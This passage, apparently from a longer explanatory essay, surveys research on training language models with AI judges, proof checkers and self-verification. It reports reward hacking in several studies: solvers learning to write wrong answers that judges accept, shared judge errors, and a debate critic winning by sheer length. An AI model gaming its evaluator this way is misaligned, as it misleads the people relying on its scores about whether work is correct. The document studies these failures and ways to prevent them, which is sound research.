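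This improved one Qwen model's programs by 14.5% and its tests by 15.6%, relative to where they started. Running the code showed which programs passed which tests, but choosing the group still relied on agreement among one model's outputs, as Internal Coherence Maximization does. Fan and colleagues found that a fixed rule for choosing the group became less reliable as the model changed. Recalibrating the rule during training with as few as ten labelled problems raised the gains to 21.6% and 24.3%. *RLAnything* (2026) also reports that training a model's programs and tests together improved both.

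Even imperfect tests can reveal differences that a judge misses when it only reads the code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares a model trained on test results with one trained on the verdicts of a strong AI judge. Running the models' programs showed a clear gap between the two. When an AI judge read the programs instead, the gap had almost vanished by 128 attempts per problem. One accepted answer counted as a success, so the judge's rare mistakes added up. If a judge has an independent 3% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one out of 128.

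### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues argue that compilers and proof checkers are better sources of reward than a model's confidence because they stay equally reliable as the model changes. Their supporting experiment used neither a compiler nor a proof checker, but gave two small Qwen models Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, one answer is 25 × 4 − 6. Finding it may take several attempts, but checking it takes one multiplication and one subtraction.

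The models trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing an expression, the model received a second prompt to check whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. Its verdict was the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained some copies with a reward for confidence and others with the true result as the reward. On 1,000 new puzzles, both models were more accurate after training on their own verdicts than after training on confidence.

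The share of correct rewards fell until about step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the solver exploiting mistakes in the checking. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The recovery doesn't prove that the model became a better judge, because the solver may have started writing expressions that were easier to judge correctly.

He and colleagues classify this reward as external, since the rules of arithmetic determine which verdicts are right. But the verdicts came from the model's own weights, so this was a closed loop. The training drew on computation that the model could do when asked to check an answer but had not done reliably when writing one. The wording of the prompt also mattered. One base model learned with a detailed prompt to evaluate the expression and not look for its own solution, but failed with a shorter list of checks.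 A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from above 60% to over 80%.

### Checking proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which no interpreter can run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge for such proofs at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors 0.5 and one with a fatal error 0. The judge then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. For a predicted score s′ and an expert's score s, the reward was

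1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward gives a judge full marks for assigning a flawed proof the right low score, even if the fault the judge describes doesn't exist. Experts therefore scored some of the judge's criticisms too, and the researchers trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, on those scores. It checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score. When the researchers multiplied its score into the reward, this raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier made these quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

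As the model wrote harder proofs, the researchers replaced the experts' labels with extra computation. The judge reads each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times. A majority of these checks must confirm the fault. The lowest score becomes the label if enough of the readings that gave it pass this test. If the checks confirm no faults in any reading, the label is 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with experts' judgments.

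If a single reading finds a certain error 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent readings will find it 97% of the time. Training the judge on the resulting label teaches it to find in one reading what used to take many, much as Samuel's evaluator learned from its own look-ahead. If the judge never notices an error, more readings don't help. The proof gets a label of 1, and training teaches the judge to accept it. The method also depends on the meta-verifier, which learned from experts which criticisms to accept.

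The researchers used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. This model had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws, so they also rewarded it for grading itself accurately. With many attempts and repeated checking, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the trained judge's grading, but they reflect the writing and the checking together.

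### Formal proofs

A proof in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need a judge of this kind. The proof is a computer file, and a program checks every step. A proof with a gap fails however convincing it sounds, and the program doesn't change when the prover does. Yang and colleagues point out that rewards from execution or formal acceptance may still depend on rules and environments that people created. For proofs, the most important human contribution is often the statement to be proved.

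A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this may formalize a true theorem as a false statement, which no prover can prove. The opposite mistake is to include conditions that contradict each other. Anything claimed of every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is trivial to prove, because there are no such numbers.

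A prover that practises on badly translated statements still gets correct feedback on whether its proofs are valid, but a judge trained on the same results to judge whether the original theorems are true will learn some falsehoods. A prover that can choose its own statements may also learn to pick those with trivial proofs.

If a theorem is stated correctly, a fixed checker can judge proofs far beyond its designers' own mathematics. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published that month by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the day after its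 release, following several independent checks. People still had to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to follow all 17 million lines to know that it was true.

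## When a model learns to convince its own judge

Unlike a proof checker, a language model may accept a wrong answer because it looks right, and a solver trained on its verdicts can learn to write more such answers. Zhou had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

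### The experiment

The main results come from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 GSM8K problems four times each and scored every answer from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. When it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the two became a preference pair. When judging, it saw the final answer and a short explanation, but no answer key. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones on 1,319 other problems, and Zhou used its results only for measurement.

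Zhou switched off the solver's usual reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to accept. This makes the setting somewhat artificial. When the same model was allowed to reason, it got 84% of a related set of problems right.

Training changed the answers themselves. When a frozen copy of the original judge graded a sample of wrong answers from before and after the first round, it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. In RecurSE, by contrast, the reward rose because of the format of the verdicts.

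As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than one point, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only three points, so this solver could hardly learn even from correct verdicts. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn from its own verdicts.

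### How large the gap can be

Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b its false-positive rate. The pass rate is

p = at + (1 − a)b,

so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

p − a = (1 − a)b − a(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a.

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second subtracts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, in which case it equals the solver's error rate. In one of Zhou's runs, a was about 0.20 after training, t was 0.965 and b was 0.906, so the gap was 72 points out of a possible 80.

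Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it only says that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The part that could fail is the use of the solver's accuracy before training to predict the largest gap afterwards, which works only if training doesn't make the solver worse. The table shows how close the gap came to that limit:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
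|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too strict.

Low accuracy can lead to a large gap, but it doesn't always. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters started at 24% accuracy, and its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three training runs but didn't rise in two others. The effect was also weaker with a Llama model, whose judge accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at the start. Zhou therefore suggests estimating the risk before training by multiplying the solver's error rate by the judge's false-positive rate.

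### Why other judges accepted the same errors

One might expect judges from other companies to catch errors that a Qwen solver had learned to get past a Qwen judge. Zhou had a Llama judge and a Gemma judge mark the same answers, though neither had taken part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
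| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer was hardly better than using the Llama judge alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only 24% of the wrong answers before training (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76), so shared errors nearly doubled the figure. Shared errors mattered less after training because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent judges with the same false-positive rates.

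Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that half of a solver's wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three judges would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Instead, they do so 36.5% of the time, almost always when the answer looks plausible. If the solver learns to make all its wrong answers look plausible, the figure rises to 73%. Agreement between these judges is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

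Zhou proves that no ordinary voting rule avoids this problem if every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. The proof doesn't cover a judge that uses other evidence, such as the result of running a program. Training with the unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

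### Shared errors in other tests

Models share errors even when nobody has trained a solver to exploit them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. With n = 9 and φ = 0.39, this comes to 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, and unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the ground truth was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli included many items on which people disagreed.

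More capable models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one four-option test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

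Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when one judge marked a medical criterion wrongly, three other judges repeated the mistake 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

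Choosing judges from different families helps less than these correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If their false-positive rates are b₁ and b₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)).

Suppose that two judges each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance, the share of false claims that both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and improving both judges so that each accepts 15% reduces joint acceptance to 6.8%. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which used classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8%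 to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, joint acceptance rose slightly.

They also show how to find some shared errors without labels. A judge that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them, and if two judges accept both claims, they share an error. But a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check can't catch its errors.

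### Answering before judging

The judge in Zhou's experiment already had instructions to "solve the problem independently". When Zhou told it more firmly to work out the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample containing about 90 of them. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, and counted the solver's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer, even though the judge could still see the solver's answer.

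Hiding the solver's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

When 20% of answers are right, there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. The judge's ordinary verdict conveyed about 0.07 bits before training and less than 0.01 afterwards, while a verdict based on the judge's own answer conveyed about 0.62.

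The same weights can supply this much more information because a GSM8K problem contains everything needed to answer it, and the judge used very little of that when giving an ordinary verdict. Writing its own answer first makes the judge do the calculation, when it might otherwise just check whether the solver's answer looks reasonable.

Some of the gain may come from the judge being allowed to reason at greater length. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens. In the version of the experiment with a Gemma solver, the judge that answered first was a Qwen model with reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Giving the ordinary judge the same reasoning mode and token limit would show how much the order of the steps matters.

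Zhou also derives a limit on how often a judge that answers first can accept a wrong answer. Let s be the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the solver got wrong. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has produced the same wrong answer itself, which can't happen more often than it makes a mistake. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s.

With s at about 93%, the limit is 7%. The measured rate was lower, because two wrong calculations usually give different numbers.

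This limit, which Zhou calls the independence bound, assumes that the solver's answer doesn't influence the judge's, and that a program can tell whether the two match. The accuracy s also has to be measured on the questions the solver got wrong, because the limit can be much higher when the judge and solver fail on the same questions. Suppose the judge is right on 93% of all questions and the solver on 90%. If all the judge's mistakes are on questions the solver also got wrong, the judge is wrong on 70% of those, so the limit is 70% instead of 7%.

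The judge with firmer instructions had a false-positive rate far above 7%, so it can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou calculates from the excess that at least 1.2 bits of information about the solver's answer leaked into the judge's own. That figure assumes the judge worked out an answer, but it may have simply accepted whatever looked right.

When Zhou used the judge's own answers as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the solver had not learned to get wrong answers accepted. But the solver's accuracy stayed flat, much as it had with the answer key. Zhou didn't train the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether training could make the judge's quick verdicts match those it reaches after answering the question.

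### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The method is limited by how well the judge can solve the problem itself. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own program first, the gap between the pass rate and the true success rate of the chosen programs fell from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the same step widened the gap from 59 points to 64.

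*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports the same weakness in a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another Claude model wrote programs in batches of eight, and each new batch started from the two programs with the best combined score from the judge and some visible tests. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct.

One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. In two runs, the judge gave high scores to 90 and 93 of the 96 programs even though they failed the hidden tests. A typical one merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the number of failing programs with high scores fell to zero in both runs.

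On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, the judge's own solution was wrong. The number of faulty programs with high scores rose in both runs, from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. In one run, the programs ended with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

Gozel suggests asking a judge to solve a few tasks before relying on it to mark them. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the complete success there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only four faulty programs. The study covers four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study also reports that none of 24 standard judge set-ups in popular software made the judge answer first. Nine included an instruction to work through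 the problem with the other answer already in view, which is close to the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

### A loop that did work

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, called RLSR, that made solvers more accurate. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved problems, and a frozen copy of it judged the final answers.

The researchers tried four prompts for the judge on Countdown puzzles. The solver learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the solver improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers. On simple integration problems, accuracy rose even though the judge misjudged about 10% of answers. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, the model reached 43%, an improvement of 8%, and then levelled off.

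In another run, GPT-4o judged a different Qwen model, whose score on the competition problems rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. If GPT-4o had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected every right answer to a problem it couldn't solve. An ordinary judge can recognize some of those right answers because an integral is easy to check by differentiating it, and a Countdown expression is easy to check too. Checking the final number in a word problem usually means doing most of the work again.

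This is probably the main reason the two results differ, but there are other possible reasons. Simonds and colleagues let the solver reason and showed the judge only its final answer, while Zhou suppressed the solver's reasoning and showed the judge an explanation that could be persuasive. Simonds and colleagues also used a program to measure false positives and revised the Countdown prompt to reduce them. Without the outside information from that program, they might have kept one of the three prompts that failed. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

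Those three prompts show that an easy check doesn't guarantee success either. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o much harder to exploit than the small Qwen judge and suggest that stronger models may make safer judges. Gozel's interval task is a counterexample, since the stronger Claude model was the one fooled by the faulty programs.

### Answers that can't be matched

An essay has no final number to compare. The judge could still write its own answer and use it as a guide, but this helps little when that answer is wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 written responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had people mark them. They then measured how well judges agreed with those people. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement scores:

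| Reference answer shown to the judge | All questions | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Its own | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Written by a person | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A correct reference answer gives the judge outside information, and it helped most where the judge couldn't solve the problem itself. A much smaller model with human-written references agreed with people better than GPT-4o did with references it wrote itself. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that without a reference, judges gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, mostly toward human judgments.

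Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. When the judges could see the original article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, perhaps because the judges treated harmless differences as mistakes. A judge that wrote its own summary first might do the same.

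The judge may do better to commit to something narrower than a whole answer. Before reading a summary, it could note the dates and figures in the article, then check whether the summary gets them right. Zhou suggests having judges commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but has not tried it. But breaking an answer into yes/no questions would lose some of the protection that numerical answers give. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so the judge's false-positive rate equals its error rate. And if a rubric has the wrong criteria, committing to it in advance doesn't help.

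Another option is to have a critic argue against the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a frozen, weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, it passed a growing share of solutions while accuracy eventually fell, as one would expect from Zhou's results. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

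Some of the added stability may have come from slower training, since Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate when there was a critic. They could also compare the judge's verdicts with an answer key, which nobody would have for an essay. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every argument by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this, but left less room to explain a complicated mistake.
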